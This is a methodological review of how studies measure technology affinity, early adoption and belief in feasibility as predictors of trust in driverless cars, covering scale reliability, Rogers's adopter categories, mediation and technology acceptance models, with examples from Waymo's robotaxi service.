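Surveys about trust are often long, and nine or twelve statements on one trait leave less room for other questions. Wessel, Attig and Franke (2019) therefore offered a four-statement version of their scale in *ATI-S*. Karrer-Gauß and colleagues also offer a four-statement version of the TA-EG, which cuts its length by two thirds.

Cutting the scale from nine statements to four reduces its reliability only slightly. An alpha of 0.90 for nine statements implies an average correlation of 0.50 between them, and four statements with the same average correlation have a reliability of 0.80. If affinity and trust truly correlated at 0.40, and trust were measured perfectly, a researcher would find a correlation of about 0.38 with the full scale and 0.36 with the short one. The short scale may lose more in coverage. Henrich and colleagues kept all nine statements because the scale's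 creators had advised that four don't capture the trait in the same detail.

For schoolchildren and people who struggle with long sentences, Henrich and colleagues reduced the measure to one picture question. It shows pairs of circles that overlap to different degrees, and people choose the pair that best shows how connected they feel to technology. In two studies, the first with 524 German adults, the answers correlated with the ATI and the TA-EG at 0.44 to 0.68. The nurses in Kim and colleagues' study also rated their own affinity from 0 to 10, and these ratings correlated with their ATI scores at 0.46. Asking people directly how much affinity they have therefore ranks them rather differently from asking what they do and enjoy.

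Wessel and colleagues also suggested that a short affinity scale can show whether participants in a user study differ from the people who will eventually use the system. They may differ because volunteers select themselves. The same check is useful in surveys about trust, because affinity will correlate more weakly with other measures in a group whose members have similar affinity. The Korean nurses' scores had a standard deviation of 0.79, against 1.08 in Franke and colleagues' population-matched sample. In a group as uniform as the nurses, a correlation that would be 0.40 in the general population would be about 0.30.

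### Rogers's adopter categories

Early adoption has a precise definition that has nothing to do with enjoyment or skill. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), Everett Rogers ranked people by when they adopted an innovation compared with others in the same community. If the adoption dates follow a bell curve, their average and standard deviation divide people into five categories:

- Innovators adopt more than two standard deviations before the average date (2.5%).
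- Early adopters adopt between two and one standard deviations before it (13.5%).
- The early majority adopts in the last standard deviation before it (34%).
- The late majority adopts in the first standard deviation after it (34%).
- Laggards adopt later than that (16%).

The percentages come from the bell curve, with some rounding. About 2.28% of a bell curve lies more than two standard deviations below the average, and 13.59% lies between one and two standard deviations below it. Suppose people in a town bought their first smartphones in 2013 on average, with a standard deviation of three years. The innovators would have bought theirs before 2007, the early adopters between 2007 and 2010, and the laggards after 2016.

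Rogers's categories therefore divide a population into fixed shares, with early adopters making up 13.5% by definition. If 40% of the people in a survey call themselves early adopters, they are using the term more loosely than Rogers did. In ordinary speech the term usually includes his innovators, and in research on trust it often means anyone who takes up technology sooner than most.

The categories are also hard to apply while an innovation is still spreading, because nobody knows the average adoption date yet. In the University of Southern California's survey, 5% of Los Angeles residents had recently used a driverless ride service. If everyone in the city eventually uses one, these riders are the innovators and the first few early adopters. If only half ever do, they are the first tenth of all adopters, and most of them are early adopters. A researcher in 2026 can record who has ridden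 so far, but can't tell which of Rogers's categories a rider belongs to.

### Measuring the readiness to adopt

To predict trust in a new system, researchers need to identify likely early adopters before the system arrives. In *A Conceptual and Operational Definition of Personal Innovativeness in the Domain of Information Technology* (1998), Ritu Agarwal and Jayesh Prasad argued that adoption dates describe past behavior and are little help in predicting what people will do next. They proposed instead measuring a trait, the willingness to try out any new information technology.

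Their questionnaire has four statements. They cover being the first among one's peers to try new information technology, hesitating to try it (which researchers score in reverse), looking for ways to experiment with it, and liking to experiment with it. The last is very similar to statement 2 of the ATI, about testing what new systems can do, so even this short scale overlaps with affinity. Rosa might agree that she likes to experiment but disagree with the statement about being first.

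A. Parasuraman's *Technology Readiness Index* (2000) measures people's readiness to embrace new technology at home and at work. It has 36 statements on optimism, innovativeness, discomfort and insecurity. In *An Updated and Streamlined Technology Readiness Index* (2015), Parasuraman and Charles Colby reduced it to 16 statements, four on each topic.

Researchers who study trust should be careful with the total score on the Technology Readiness Index, because one part of it measures insecurity, which Parasuraman described as including distrust of technology and doubts about whether it will work properly. If they used the total score to predict trust in driverless cars, the predictor would already include a measure of trust. The innovativeness part avoids this problem and is available separately.

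But the four innovativeness statements in the newer version cover more than early adoption. One is about being among the first of one's friends to acquire new technology. The others are about advising people on it, keeping up with developments, and working out new products without help. Rosa would probably agree with those three and score quite high on innovativeness, even though her phone is eight years old. The gadget buyer, who has never wondered how his devices work, might agree only about being first and keeping up. If a study found that innovative people trust driverless cars, the researcher could analyze the four statements separately to see whether the link comes from buying early or from technical confidence.

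### Self-description and records

People who say they are the first among their friends to adopt new technology are judging themselves against those friends. A software engineer who buys most things before 95% of the population may disagree with the statement because her colleagues buy them even earlier. A retired teacher may agree because he bought a tablet two years before anyone else in his choir. Rogers's definition compares each person with the whole community, so it would rank the engineer as the earlier adopter.

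People may also describe themselves as they would like to be. Dated records of what they bought or used avoid this problem. For example, a ride company could count the days between the opening of its service in a city and each customer's first ride. This is better than comparing calendar dates, because a Tampa resident who first rode in a Waymo in October 2026, when the service opened to everyone there, may be as eager as someone in another city who started years earlier.

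Records also have weaknesses. Some people buy late because they are short of money, live outside the service area, or already have a device that works. Others get a new phone early because their employer provides it. When no company records are available, researchers have to ask people what they did and when, and memory is unreliable. Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross's classic 1943 study of how hybrid seed corn spread among Iowa farmers relied on the farmers' recollections of when they had first planted it.

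One purchase is also a poor measure of a person's general readiness to adopt new products. Suppose the dates on which people adopt any two products correlate at 0.20. A single date then has a reliability of 0.20 as a measure of this readiness, while the average over ten products has a reliability of 0.71. If the true correlation between this readiness and trust were 0.40, a researcher would find only 0.18 using one product and 0.34 using ten. A weak correlation based on one purchase is therefore poor evidence that early adopters are no more trusting than other people.

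For a study of driverless cars, adoption records should cover other products. People who have used a driverless car have formed an opinion of it, so a link between early rides and trust may reflect the effect of riding rather than a general tendency to adopt early. Kaufman and colleagues asked whether people had ever ridden in an autonomous vehicle and how often they had used each of eight driving aids, such as lane assist. These questions measure experience with the technology, which is worth including in its own right, but not how soon people take up new things in general.

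Age is an even weaker substitute. Kaufman and colleagues chose to study young adults partly because they expected young people to be comfortable with new technology and to adopt driverless cars early. That is a sensible reason to choose a population. But their participants, who averaged under 21, must have included many late adopters, and only a direct question or a record could have identified them.

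A good study could ask people whether they want to be first to use new technology and also collect records of when they adopted it. If only their answers predict trust, early adopters' image of themselves may matter more than their behavior. If only the adoption dates predict trust, it would be worth checking whether income explains the link, since people with more money can buy sooner.

### When the label and the contents differ

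The jingle fallacy is the assumption that two measures with the same name measure the same thing. Research on automated driving has a clear example. *Cross-country differences in willingness to use conditionally automated driving systems* (Öztürk, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2025) reported on a survey of 7,896 drivers in eight countries. It found that "technology affinity" was linked to willingness to use a car that drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. The researchers measured technology affinity with the four innovativeness statements from the Technology Readiness Index, including one about being "among the first in my circle of friends" to acquire new technology.

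Öztürk and colleagues treat technology affinity, adoption and aptitude as names for one trait, although the statements themselves are sound and their source is named. Rosa has the affinity and the aptitude but has adopted nothing new for eight years. The finding is mainly about people who describe themselves as early to acquire technology and good at handling it, so it is not evidence about people like her.

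Kaufman and colleagues say that their four affinity questions come from the ATI scale, but the sample question they print, "I am quick to incorporate new technologies into my life", is not among the scale's nine published statements. The closest are statements 2 and 4, which also mention new systems but are about testing a system and trying it out intensively. None of the nine is about how soon people adopt a technology or whether they make it part of their lives.

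Their four-question affinity score therefore reflects early adoption at least in part. If it predicts trust only weakly compared with other predictors, the same may not be true of the ATI.

Mislabeling a trait can change a study's conclusion. If, for example, early adoption correlates with trust in driverless cars at 0.30 and affinity at 0.10, a study that measures early adoption but calls it affinity will report three times the true correlation for affinity. A reviewer who averages that study with one that used the ATI will get 0.20, which is wrong for both traits. The reviewer may then look for differences between the countries or the cars to explain why the results disagree, when they disagree because the questionnaires measured different traits.

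Readers can avoid this problem by reading a scale's statements before the paper's conclusions. If a paper gives only the scale's name and one example, readers can at least compare that example with the published scale. Researchers can make this easier by printing every statement they used, along with the questionnaire's introduction and answer options.

### Choosing a measure

The choice depends on what the researcher wants to know about the people in the study.

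| Question | Suitable measure | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Do people who like exploring technology trust the system more? | All nine ATI statements | Reversed statements that don't fit with the others |
| Do people who take up technology sooner trust it more? | Agarwal and Prasad's four statements, with dated records of several products if possible | Overlap with affinity; differences in income and access |
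| Are the participants keener on technology than the public? | The four-statement ATI, or the full scale if there is room | Whether the comparison group answered the same version |
| Do beliefs about the effects of technology predict trust in one system? | The TA-EG statements on good and bad consequences, scored separately | Statements that already express trust |

To find out whether affinity or early adoption matters more, a study has to measure both in the same people, and about equally well. Suppose that early adoption correlates with trust at 0.40 and with affinity at 0.60, and that affinity has no link with trust beyond what early adoption explains. If the researcher measures affinity with a reliability of 0.90 but early adoption with a single question whose reliability is 0.50, a model that includes both gives affinity a coefficient of about 0.14 instead of the true value of zero.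 Because the question measures early adoption so poorly, the model attributes part of early adoption's link with trust to affinity.

The more closely the two traits are related, the more respondents a study also needs to separate their effects. If their scores correlate at 0.60, it needs about 1.6 times as many people to estimate each coefficient as precisely as it could with unrelated traits. At 0.80, it needs about 2.8 times as many. Researchers should therefore report this correlation. When it is very high and the study is small, finding an effect of one trait and not the other may reflect little more than chance.

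People like Rosa and the gadget buyer are informative because they are high on one trait and low on the other. If the two scores follow bell curves and correlate at 0.60, about 30% of people are above average on one and below average on the other. A researcher with a limited budget could first give both scales to a large group, then invite a disproportionate number of these people to the main study. That sample would not represent the public, so the researcher would have to reweight it before applying its averages and correlations to the population.

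## Measuring the belief that a technology is feasible

Kaufman and colleagues measured affinity with four questions but feasibility belief with only one. The young adults in their study rated the statement that an autonomous vehicle (AV) and the infrastructure it needs "are practically feasible", from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Weighting the averages of the high-trust and low-trust groups by their sizes gives an overall average of about 2.96, just below the midpoint of 3. Many people may have had no opinion, disagreed with one another, or understood the statement in different ways.

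### Where the statement comes from

The statement is number 12 of 26 in the Autonomous Vehicle Acceptance Model questionnaire. Hewitt, Politis and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Public Perception of Self-Driving Cars*, adapted the questionnaire from a general model of technology acceptance and that model's version for in-car technology. They grouped the statements under nine topics and put this one under "facilitating conditions", the belief that organization and infrastructure exist to support a system.

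The other two statements in that topic, "I have the knowledge necessary to use the vehicle" and one about having adequate control over the journey, are not about feasibility. Someone who has never learned to drive may doubt that they could operate an automated car and still be sure that the car works. The three statements together are therefore not a ready-made feasibility scale.

Hewitt and colleagues asked 187 Americans to fill in the whole questionnaire six times, for six cars ranging from one with no automation to one with no steering or speed controls. Ratings for facilitating conditions fell as automation increased, and they concluded that people saw the technology as "less ready" at the higher levels. But a car without a steering wheel gives its passenger less control, and when they averaged only the statements about control and knowledge, to compare their results with an older survey,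 that average fell too. The decline may therefore have little to do with feasibility. Everyone also rated the cars in the same order, so some of the decline could come from fatigue or from comparing each car with the one before.

Kaufman and colleagues used only statement 12, which avoided mixing feasibility with control and knowledge but left out the description that had accompanied it. Hewitt and colleagues' respondents had just read what "the vehicle" could do, whereas the newer version refers only to "the AV". One student may picture a robotaxi, and another a car she could buy that would drive on the motorway while she slept.

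### What the statement leaves open

The statement combines two claims, one about the vehicle and one about the infrastructure. Someone who thinks the cars work but the roads aren't ready can't answer it accurately. If they choose 3, their answer looks the same as that of someone who has never thought about it.

People also differ in what infrastructure they think the cars need. Sanbonmatsu, Strayer and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive underpinnings of beliefs and confidence in beliefs about fully automated vehicles*, gave 114 Americans a true-or-false quiz about driverless cars. One false statement was that the cars would need beacons every 10 to 20 yards in every road. Someone who believed this could reasonably call the infrastructure infeasible while being very confident in the cars themselves.

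The word "practically" can mean "in practice" or "almost". The statement also doesn't specify a place, a time or a passenger. A driverless taxi may be feasible in central Nashville but not on a mountain track, or for most passengers but not for someone who needs help getting into the car.

Some people may also take "feasible" to include making a profit. Someone who sees driverless cars carrying passengers every day could still disagree that the technology is practically feasible because they doubt it can make money. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*).

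### Feasibility and related beliefs

Feasibility is easy to confuse with usefulness, safety, desirability and the date a technology will arrive. The table shows how a London taxi driver who has read about robotaxis in American cities might respond to four statements from Hewitt and colleagues' questionnaire. It also shows how she might answer a question about timing, which the questionnaire doesn't cover.

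| Belief | Statement or question | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | "The vehicle and infrastructure necessary to use the vehicle are practically feasible" | Agree: they already work in America |
| Usefulness | "Using the vehicle would enable me to reach my destination quickly" | Disagree: she knows better routes |
| Safety | "Using the vehicle would enable me to reach my destination safely" | Agree: it never gets tired |
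| Desirability | "Using the vehicle would be a good idea" | Disagree: it would put her friends out of work |
| Arrival date | When will driverless taxis be common in London? | 2035: she expects regulators to be slow |

Her objection is common. Jervis (2026) reported in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* that job losses are what Britons fear most about driverless cars. People who fear that the cars will replace drivers presumably expect them to work. Conversely, a blind man who lives at the end of an unpaved road might badly want a driverless car, yet doubt that one will ever reach his house.

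Surveys of public support for AI don't measure feasibility beliefs either. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) analyzed surveys of 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 about autonomous cars, surgery, weapons and cyber defense. People who were familiar with AI were more likely to support every use except weapons. But a person can oppose autonomous weapons because she expects them to work very well, so low support doesn't imply doubts about feasibility.

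Horowitz and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Schepman and Rodway, which found that comfort with particular uses of AI often predicted people's general attitudes to AI better than did their beliefs about what it could do. A study of feasibility beliefs and trust should therefore measure comfort separately. Otherwise, researchers may mistake an effect of comfort for an effect of feasibility beliefs.

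The trust measure can also overlap with feasibility. Kaufman and colleagues' ten-question trust score includes a question on whether autonomous vehicles will "adapt well to new environments". Someone who thinks the cars can only cope with a few well-mapped cities will probably give low ratings on both that question and feasibility. Part of the link between the two scores would come from asking nearly the same thing twice. A researcher can check how much by recalculating the trust score without that question.

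### Confidence and knowledge

Before the quiz, Sanbonmatsu and colleagues asked their participants what they thought of driverless cars and how sure they were. One statement was that the first generation would be "unsafe for many years because of problems with the technology". The statement combines safety, timing and a cause, so it measures feasibility belief only loosely. Answers averaged close to the middle of the scale but varied widely.

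Most people (72%) were somewhat or highly certain of their opinions, but far fewer knew much about driverless cars. On eight questions, 42.1% of people got five or fewer right, while guessing would produce an average of four. Only 32.5% knew that a driverless car might have no steering wheel, and 44.7% believed that it would need a human driver in bad weather or heavy traffic.

Confidence was almost uncorrelated with quiz scores (r = 0.05). It was more closely related to how much people thought they knew (0.46) and to their general self-confidence (0.29). Sanbonmatsu and colleagues hadn't checked the quiz's reliability, and low reliability would weaken the quiz's correlation with any other measure. But quiz scores correlated at about 0.27 with how favorable people's beliefs were, so the quiz was measuring something relevant.

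Confident people also held more extreme opinions, whether positive or negative (0.45). On any scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", two people who think a technology equally feasible may therefore choose 4 and 5 only because one is more confident. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking how likely the technology is to work and, separately, how sure the respondent is of that answer. A "don't know" option would also distinguish people with no opinion from people who think the chances are even.

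It is less clear whether teaching people about the technology would change their beliefs. In Sanbonmatsu and colleagues' survey, people who knew less had more negative views, but those who already liked the cars may have read more about them. Washington State University's *Trust, more than knowledge, critical for acceptance of fully autonomous vehicles* describes a study in which knowing more did not by itself make people see the cars as less risky, because they also needed to trust the cars more. The two studies measured different outcomes, and a person can learn that a car needs no beacons and still consider it dangerous. Neither finding shows that a leaflet about how the cars work would make people trust them.

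### The cost of using a single statement

When both measures contain random error, the expected correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of feasibility × reliability of trust)

Suppose the true correlation between feasibility belief and trust is 0.50, and the reliability is 0.60 for the feasibility statement and 0.90 for the trust questionnaire. The product of the reliabilities is 0.54, and its square root is about 0.73, so the researcher would find a correlation of about 0.50 × 0.73, or 0.37. Feasibility belief would appear to explain 13.5% of the variance in trust instead of 25%.

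As with affinity and early adoption, unequal reliability can distort a comparison. Suppose feasibility and affinity both truly correlate with trust at 0.40. If a researcher measures affinity with a nine-statement scale whose reliability is 0.90, and measures feasibility less reliably, she could find correlations of 0.36 for affinity and only 0.29 for feasibility.

Researchers can reverse the calculation by dividing the observed correlation by the same square root. In the first example, 0.37 divided by 0.73 gives roughly 0.50. This is the standard correction for unreliability, but it depends on knowing the reliabilities. If the researcher had assumed a reliability of 0.40 for the feasibility statement, the corrected correlation would be 0.61, and at 0.80 it would be 0.43. She should report the uncorrected correlation as well and show how the corrected one changes with the assumed reliability.

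The 0.60 is only an illustration. Hewitt and colleagues report an alpha of 0.893 for the three facilitating conditions statements together, which implies that the statements correlate at about 0.74 on average. That would be encouraging for a single statement if all three measured feasibility, but not all of them do, so it shows little about how reliably statement 12 measures that belief. If the team calculated alpha from the answers about all six cars together, differences between the cars would also have raised it.

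A more direct check is to ask the same people twice and correlate their answers. A week or two between the two is a reasonable compromise. People asked again after only ten minutes may remember what they chose. If the gap is three months and a robotaxi service opens in their city in the meantime, some will have changed their minds for good reason, and the statement will look less reliable than it is.

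### A measure with several statements

A better measure would begin with a description of one system in one place. For example: "A driverless taxi carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Please think about driverless taxis in Denver over the next 12 months." Respondents could then rate how likely each of these statements is to be true:

- A driverless taxi could complete an ordinary trip across the city without human help.
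- It could complete the same trip at night in heavy rain.
- It would often get stuck in situations that a human driver could handle (reversed).
- The city's roads and signs would be good enough for driverless taxis.
- Companies could charge, clean and repair enough of them to serve the whole city.

The first three statements are about the vehicle and the last two are about what supports it, so the researcher can compare the two averages before combining them. If some people are confident about the cars but not the support, she should keep the scores separate. She could also use a separate question to ask in what year, if ever, people expect to be able to hail a driverless taxi anywhere in the city. None of the statements is about trust, feeling safe, or whether the taxis are a good idea.

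These five statements vary more than five versions of the same sentence would, so they would probably correlate with one another only moderately. If their average correlation were 0.45, the five together would still have a reliability of about 0.80. With a true correlation of 0.50 and the same trust questionnaire as before, the researcher would measure a correlation of about 0.43 instead of 0.37.

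The list would need testing. Researchers could first ask a dozen people to think aloud as they answer, which would show, for instance, whether they count a technician watching from a control room as "human help". They could then give the statements to taxi drivers who oppose the technology because it threatens their jobs. If the measure works, many of these drivers should score high on feasibility and low on desirability. Low scores on both would suggest that the feasibility statements are probably measuring general dislike.

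### When the system is already in service

Most of Waymo's growth came after Kaufman and colleagues published their survey in September 2024. Hong reports that by February 2026 the company had provided just over 20 million rides, 15 million of them in 2025. It was then giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. By the end of October it was operating in 15 American cities. In September 2026 it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, according to Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

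In a national survey on whether a driverless car can carry passengers, averaging the responses combines answers to different questions. Waymo says that it is "no longer proving a concept", and for residents of the cities it serves, the answer is now a matter of fact. Those who disagree are either misinformed or have a more demanding standard in mind. People in towns without the service still have to make a prediction.

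The open questions now are how well the service works, where, and at what cost. Hubbard notes that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, which bears on whether the business can last. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues defined a fully automated car as one that can drive on all roads in all conditions, and a taxi that stays within a service area doesn't meet that definition. It also doesn't match any of Hewitt and colleagues' six descriptions. Their second-highest level is a car that drives itself only on large highways, and their highest has no geographical limits, so researchers who want to ask about robotaxis need to write a new description.

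Feasibility belief may also predict trust less well once a service is running, because more people agree that it works. Suppose that feasibility scores correlate with trust at 0.40, and that a successful launch halves the standard deviation of the feasibility scores. Even if each point of feasibility is still associated with the same difference in trust, the correlation falls to about 0.21. A researcher who compared surveys from before and after the launch might wrongly conclude that feasibility had stopped mattering to people.

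Seeing a service in operation doesn't necessarily convince people that it is safe. In the University of Southern California's survey, only 9% of Los Angeles County residents rated driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any means of transport (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*). Yet 23% rated them safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for Uber or Lyft. The researchers could not tell whether people doubted Waymo's technology or worried about how other drivers would react to its cars. Questions about feasibility need to separate these two concerns as well, since a car that drives well can still be hit by another driver.

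In Texas, where Waymo also operates, the public debate has moved on to the conditions for using the cars. Ardary (2026) reported in *Poll* that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies.

The meaning of an answer depends on when and where people give it, so surveys should record the date, the respondent's postcode, and whether they have seen or used a driverless car. Even a few weeks can matter. In late October 2026, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area in one week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

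Researchers could use expansions like this to test whether a working service changes feasibility beliefs. They could survey people on both sides of a planned boundary before the service opens, then survey the same people again three months after it opens. If belief in feasibility rises more inside the boundary than outside it, the service is a likely cause. The comparison would probably understate the effect, because people living just outside will also see the cars and hear about them from friends.

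## Choosing a model of how the predictors lead to trust

A correlation between affinity and trust in driverless cars shows that the two tend to go together, but not how one might lead to the other. Rosa, the hobbyist, might trust the car because she can see what it would be useful for, or because she expects machines in general to be reliable. A list of correlations fits both explanations. To choose between them, a researcher needs a model of what comes first and how it affects trust.

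The route from affinity to trust matters to anyone who wants to act on the findings. If affinity raises trust by making the car seem useful, a taxi company could gain the trust of people with low affinity by showing them how much time the car would save. If affinity works through a general expectation about machines, that demonstration would probably have little effect. The route also determines which other measures belong in the analysis, and choosing the wrong ones can make affinity look unimportant when it isn't.

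### Mediation

Suppose a researcher asks people about driverless taxis and measures their affinity, how useful they think the taxis are, and their trust. In her model, affinity makes people see more uses for the taxis, and seeing more uses makes them trust the taxis more. Usefulness is then a mediator, meaning a variable that passes on some of another variable's effect. With every score in standard deviations, her model consists of two equations:

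usefulness = 0.40 × affinity + other influences

trust = 0.10 × affinity + 0.50 × usefulness + other influences

In the model, someone whose affinity is one standard deviation above average has a usefulness score 0.40 above average, which raises their trust by 0.40 × 0.50, or 0.20. This is the indirect effect. The direct path from affinity to trust adds another 0.10, so the total effect is 0.30, two thirds of which runs through usefulness.

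"Direct" here only means that the path doesn't pass through any mediator in the model. If the researcher had also asked respondents whether they thought driverless taxis were feasible, some of the 0.10 might have run through that belief.

*User Intent to Use DeepSeek for Healthcare Purposes* (2025), a survey about the Chinese chatbot, gives a real example with trust as the mediator. It reports a path of 0.52 from perceived usefulness to trust. Usefulness had a total effect of 0.40 on the intention to use DeepSeek for health questions, of which 0.17 was direct and 0.23, a little over half, ran through trust. Researchers call this partial mediation, because in full mediation the direct path would be zero.

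### Structural equation models

A structural equation model extends this approach to many variables at once and accounts for measurement error. Its measurement model connects each question to the trait or belief it is meant to reflect, and its structural model contains the paths between those traits and beliefs. The software estimates what several questions about trust have in common, so random error in any one of them weakens the estimated paths less. This advantage disappears when only one question measures a trait.

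The software also calculates the correlations the model implies and compares them with those in the data. The closer the match, the better the fit. In the taxi example, affinity correlates with usefulness at 0.40 and with trust at 0.30, and usefulness correlates with trust at 0.54 (0.50 plus 0.10 × 0.40). Without the direct path from affinity to trust, the model would imply a correlation between them of only 0.22 (0.40 × 0.54). The gap between 0.22 and 0.30 is evidence against full mediation.

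Her chance of noticing the gap depends on her sample size. With 1,000 respondents, a standard test would usually reject the model without the direct path. With 200 it usually wouldn't, and she might report full mediation only because her study was small.

### Where traits and trust enter the acceptance models

Most models in this field derive from the technology acceptance model. As Marikyan and Papagiannidis (2023) explain in *Technology Acceptance Model*, it predicts people's use of a system from their intention to use it, and their intention from how useful and how easy to use they think the system is. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (1989), Fred Davis found that ease of use correlated at 0.45 with current use of a system and at 0.59 with future use. Usefulness correlated more strongly with both. Davis's regressions also suggested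 that ease of use might affect use by making a system seem more useful, so from the beginning the field had a claim about mediation that was based on correlations.

Davis then tested the model over 14 weeks with Richard Bagozzi and Paul Warshaw. In *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989), perceived usefulness explained more than half of the variance in people's intentions to use the system at the end of that period. Their attitude to using it only partly mediated the effect of their beliefs on intention. Some later versions of the model keep attitude as a separate step, and others drop it. *The technology acceptance model and adopter type analysis*, which applies the model to AI, keeps it between the two beliefs and intention.

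In this model, researchers call personal traits external variables and assume that they affect intention through the beliefs. *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?* treats drivers' age, gender and personality in this way. Affinity and the readiness to adopt early would also be external variables.

Studies often assume this route without testing it. In *The Impact of Demographic Factors on Adults' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a Saudi survey about nutritional advice, the researchers matched their questions to the acceptance model only after they had designed the questionnaire. They treated personal characteristics as external variables because the original model does. Testing whether affinity works through usefulness requires estimating the direct path as well.

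Davis's model did not include trust. It dealt with workplace software, which might waste users' time but was unlikely to cause them financial loss or injury. Researchers added trust when they applied the model to riskier activities such as online shopping and banking. Li, Lai and Wang (2025) go further in *From Tools to Agents*, arguing that models designed for tools may be inadequate for AI systems that act on their own. They pooled 287 effects from studies of more than 119,000 people and found a small, shrinking reluctance to accept AI. A driverless car acts on its own, and its mistakes can injure its passengers.

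The next major model was the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), which Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003) introduced in *User Acceptance of Information Technology* after reviewing eight earlier models. It has four main predictors. Performance expectancy is close to usefulness, and effort expectancy is close to ease of use. Social influence is the belief that people who matter to you think you should use the system, and facilitating conditions are the support available for using it. The first three lead to the intention to use the system, while facilitating conditions lead to use.

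The merger dropped several traits that might have led researchers to affinity. *Revisiting UTAUT for the Age of AI* (2025) argues that the theory's core lost people's attitude to using technology, confidence in their own ability, and anxiety, and that research on AI needs to restore all three. Age, gender and experience remained, but as moderators, which change the strength of a path. Such a model might show, for example, that usefulness matters more to younger workers, but it wouldn't show whether they find the system more useful.

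UTAUT also draws on research on the diffusion of innovations. According to the reference entry *Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology*, the ideas it uses include an innovation's advantage over what people already have, its complexity, and its compatibility with how they do things. These describe how people see the innovation. None of the four predictors addresses Rogers's other question, which is who adopts early.

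The 2012 consumer version, UTAUT2, added enjoyment, value for money and habit. Enjoyment, which the model calls hedonic motivation, comes closest to affinity, but it concerns one product. Rosa might love working out how a driverless car plans its route and still find riding in one dull. The 2012 model also leaves out personality, as Nordhoff and Lehtonen (2025) point out in *Examining the effect of personality on user acceptance of conditionally automated vehicles*, and they had to add trust to it.

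Feasibility belief does not fit easily into UTAUT. Kaufman and colleagues took their feasibility statement from a questionnaire that lists it under facilitating conditions, and UTAUT has no path from facilitating conditions to trust. Nordhoff and Lehtonen's only question about facilitating conditions asks whether people could acquire the knowledge to use the car, which is different from asking about feasibility. A researcher who thinks that feasibility belief leads to trust must therefore add that path to the model and justify it.

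### Does usefulness lead to trust, or trust to usefulness?

Researchers who add trust to a model have to decide where it goes. The DeepSeek survey places it after usefulness, on the view that people's trust grows as they see what the chatbot can do for them. This order fits Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude, since beliefs come before attitudes in their framework.

Choung, David and Ross (2022), in *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*, model trust as a predictor of perceived usefulness. They surveyed college students about voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and then a representative sample of Americans about smart technologies in general. In both surveys, trust was linked to intention to use the technology through perceived usefulness and attitude. They cite earlier work on a health-tracking app in which trust had no direct effect on intention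 but made the app seem more useful.

There is also a good case for this order. *Factors influencing medical students' adoption of AI educational agents* argues that students must trust a teaching chatbot's information before they can regard the chatbot as an effective way to learn. Similarly, a parent who doesn't trust a driverless taxi to get her children to school safely won't find it useful for that trip, however quick and cheap it is.

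Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "trust". Choung and colleagues distinguish two kinds of trust, one of which covers the technology's ability, reliability and safety. Scholz and colleagues would call much of this perceived trustworthiness. A belief that the taxi drives well could sensibly come before a belief that it is useful, and willingness to depend on the taxi could then come after both. Researchers can avoid some of the confusion by reading the trust questions before deciding whether trust comes before or after usefulness in the model.

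A survey of software developers supports this explanation. In *What Needs Attention?* (2025), the quality of a generative AI tool and its output had a path of 0.60 to trust, compared with 0.14 for the tool's practical value and 0.02 for ease of use. Many studies don't measure quality separately, so their estimates of the effect of usefulness may include the effect of quality. That could be one reason the path from usefulness to trust was so much higher in the DeepSeek survey.

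The same survey also measured enjoyment of technology for its own sake, a trait similar to affinity. Developers who enjoyed technology more had stronger intentions to adopt the tools. But the model links enjoyment to intention rather than to trust, so this result doesn't show whether these developers also trust the tools more. An enthusiast might install a coding assistant for fun and still check every line it writes.

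A model can also treat trust and usefulness as parallel mediators, with no path between them. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) does this with trust and perceived benefits in a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support. Perceived bias in the chatbot had an indirect effect of −0.18 on use. The path from bias to benefits was −0.297 and the path from benefits to use was 0.476, so benefits account for about −0.14 of this effect and trust for the remaining −0.04. That division is wrong if seeing fewer benefits also makes people trust the chatbot less, or if trusting it less makes them see fewer benefits.

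### Pooling many studies

Meta-analysts have combined earlier surveys to try to find out how trust fits into the acceptance models. They usually average the correlation between each pair of measures across the studies, then fit a structural equation model to the table of averages.

*What drives people to use automated vehicles?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) combined 36 studies. Trust contributed most to acceptance, ahead of usefulness and perceived risk, and ease of use contributed least. Trust also contributed most in every subgroup, across European, Asian and American samples and both partly and fully automated vehicles. This is good evidence that trust belongs in models of driverless car acceptance, but it does not show whether trust comes before or after usefulness in the causal order.

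Two meta-analyses from 2026 place trust after usefulness in their models. *The Risk Paradox and Trust-Mediated Adoption of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) pooled 55 samples with 32,829 healthcare students and professionals. The direct path from performance expectancy to intention was 0.312 and the indirect path through trust was 0.100, so trust carried about a quarter of the total effect, compared with more than half in the DeepSeek survey. For effort expectancy, the direct path was 0.184 and the indirect path was 0.119, so trust carried about two fifths.

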